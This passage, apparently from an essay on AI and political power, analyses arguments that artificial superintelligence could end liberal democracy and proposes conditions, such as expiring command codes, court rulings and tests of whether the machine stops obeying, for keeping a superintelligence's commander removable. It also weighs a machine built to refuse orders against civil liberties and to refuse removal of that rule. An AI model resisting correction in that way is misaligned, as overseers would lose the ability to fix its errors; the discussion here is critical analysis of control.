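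On this theory, people who lose a physical restraint have to build a replacement. Rulers' need for willing soldiers has restrained them in much the same way, and a superintelligence could remove that need. Katzke and Futerman, who cite a later essay by Deudney and Devanshu Singh, doubt that any replacement would be strong enough. They suggest that the best outcome might then be an enlightened despot. Inoguchi objects that Deudney doesn't explain how the world could get the global institutions he favours without violence or a rigid hierarchy. Similarly, the theory shows why people would need new restraints but not how to make a commander accept them.

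*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* makes the gloomy case more directly. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The essay argues that:

1. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage.
2. Whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition, including the country's own army.
3. Courts, legislatures and elections would therefore survive only if that person let them.
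4. This is true whichever country builds it, so the default outcome is dictatorship, even if a democracy gets there first.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, supports the first premise. Like Forethought, he warns that elites who no longer needed other people's labour would have less reason to support democratic institutions or public education. But he presents this as an unlikely disaster worth preparing for.

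The second premise is more doubtful. A reader commenting on the essay points out that dozens of serious developers in rival countries are competing, so nobody may get an uncontested lead. The reader adds that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't use it to establish stable government. This is a good objection to the claim that superior force is enough, but it is weaker against a machine that could also govern, because the occupiers in those wars depended on soldiers and local officials who could give up or change sides.

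Insiders would plausibly defect or sabotage an illegitimate seizure of power while the superintelligence still needs a large staff.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious test of the third step. They gave a few leaders enormous power, but democracies with nuclear weapons still hold elections and change governments. Van Buuren calls these countries "restricted" democracies, because one part of what the state does is outside democratic control. Leaders may have only minutes to retaliate before enemy missiles land, which leaves no time to consult anyone. But they usually have more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. In 1985 the American government estimated that it would have two or three days to make that decision after a Soviet attack on Europe. So leaders have sole authority partly because of the strategies their countries chose.

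A state could apply the same distinction to a superintelligence and let its commander act alone only against an attack already in progress. But nuclear weapons can only be used to threaten or destroy, so they are easier to keep separate from the rest of politics. A superintelligence could also run the tax system, the police and the news, and the area outside democratic control might grow until voters had little left to decide.

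The fourth step leaves out other outcomes. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of both a despotic state and an "absent" one, which loses its authority to private groups with powerful AI. A commander might also leave democracy alone. Elections would then continue because he allowed them, and Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination. The essay's claim that democracy would survive only with the commander's permission is therefore easier to defend than its prediction of dictatorship.

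*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes two ways to avoid that outcome. One is for AI to improve slowly and for many people to have it, so that the copies of each generation could together resist the next. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) also favours spreading AI widely. It argues that the United States can't beat China at centralisation, because centralising does an authoritarian state no political harm at home. But it accepts that developers shouldn't give unverified strangers AI that can help them make a pathogen, which limits how widely anyone could safely share a superintelligence.

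The other option is to build a superintelligence that refuses any order to violate civil liberties. The state would give up some of the machine's obedience to protect its citizens from whoever was in command. For that protection to be reliable, the machine would also have to refuse to let anyone remove the rule, so nobody could correct a mistake in it. The rule might also prevent people from adopting a better form of government.

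### Three minimal conditions

If a commander's power comes from the machine's obedience, then accountability requires a way to end that obedience. At a minimum:

- The commander can lose office against his will.
- The machine stops obeying him when he does.
- The people who enforce this don't need his machine to do it.

Democracies already have ways to remove leaders from office, but a law can't make a machine stop obeying someone. Engineers would have to build it to obey whoever holds the office, and they would have to prevent an outgoing commander from retraining it before leaving. The safest method would be for the commander's authority to expire every few weeks unless the legislature and a court both entered codes. Then a commander who stopped them from meeting would lose command.

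The machine would also need a rule for disputed removals. If the commander claimed the vote to remove him was invalid, a designated court could decide, and the machine would accept its ruling. Several judges should have to agree, because they would be deciding who controlled the machine.

Independent enforcement is the hardest condition to meet. Separate codes, independent information and an off-switch would help only if the commander couldn't dismiss the people who held them. Hall proposes a modest version for Anthropic, an outside board of five to seven members that could delay a release for 90 days. A state would need a body that could act faster and had stronger powers.

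A commander could meet all three conditions and still govern badly until someone removed him, or do irreparable harm in a day. The conditions also protect only the citizens of his own country. Van Buuren argues that everyone a nuclear war would affect should have a say in the decision, and foreigners could make the same argument about commanding a superintelligence.

| Commander | Can he or they lose office? | Would the machine stop obeying? | Could others enforce this without the machine? |
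|---|---|---|---|
| President | Yes, but usually only at an election or after a slow impeachment | Only if it obeys the office and he can't retrain it | Perhaps, if Congress and the courts have their own codes and experts |
| Prime minister | Yes, within days if parliament withdraws its support | Only if command ends at once, even if he stays on as a caretaker | Perhaps, but his own party would have to act against him |
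| Legislature | Yes, at elections | Only if the old majority's authority ends when the new members take office | Probably, if courts and election officials are independent |
| Military commander | Yes, if civilian leaders dismiss him | Only if civilians control the codes | Doubtful, because they might need his own forces to remove him |
| Independent agency | With difficulty, because the law protects its heads from dismissal | Only if its authority lapses unless the legislature renews it | Perhaps, if another body controls the power supply or codes |
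| Ruling party, as in China | Only if other party leaders turn against him | Unlikely, if it obeys him personally | No, because the inspectors and the army answer to him |
| Several branches together | Yes, by different routes and at different times | Probably, if the others can withdraw their codes | Probably, unless one party controls every branch or one agency runs the machine |

Divided command meets these conditions best, and China's ruling party meets them least. Under divided command, the people who might need to stop one commander would already hold some of the controls.

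Many of the answers in the table depend on whether the engineering works, and a state could test this before the machine became too powerful to resist. The state could transfer command on a routine date, have the former commander give the machine an order, and let independent observers check whether it refused. If the machine obeyed, the courts and the legislature would still be strong enough to shut it down.
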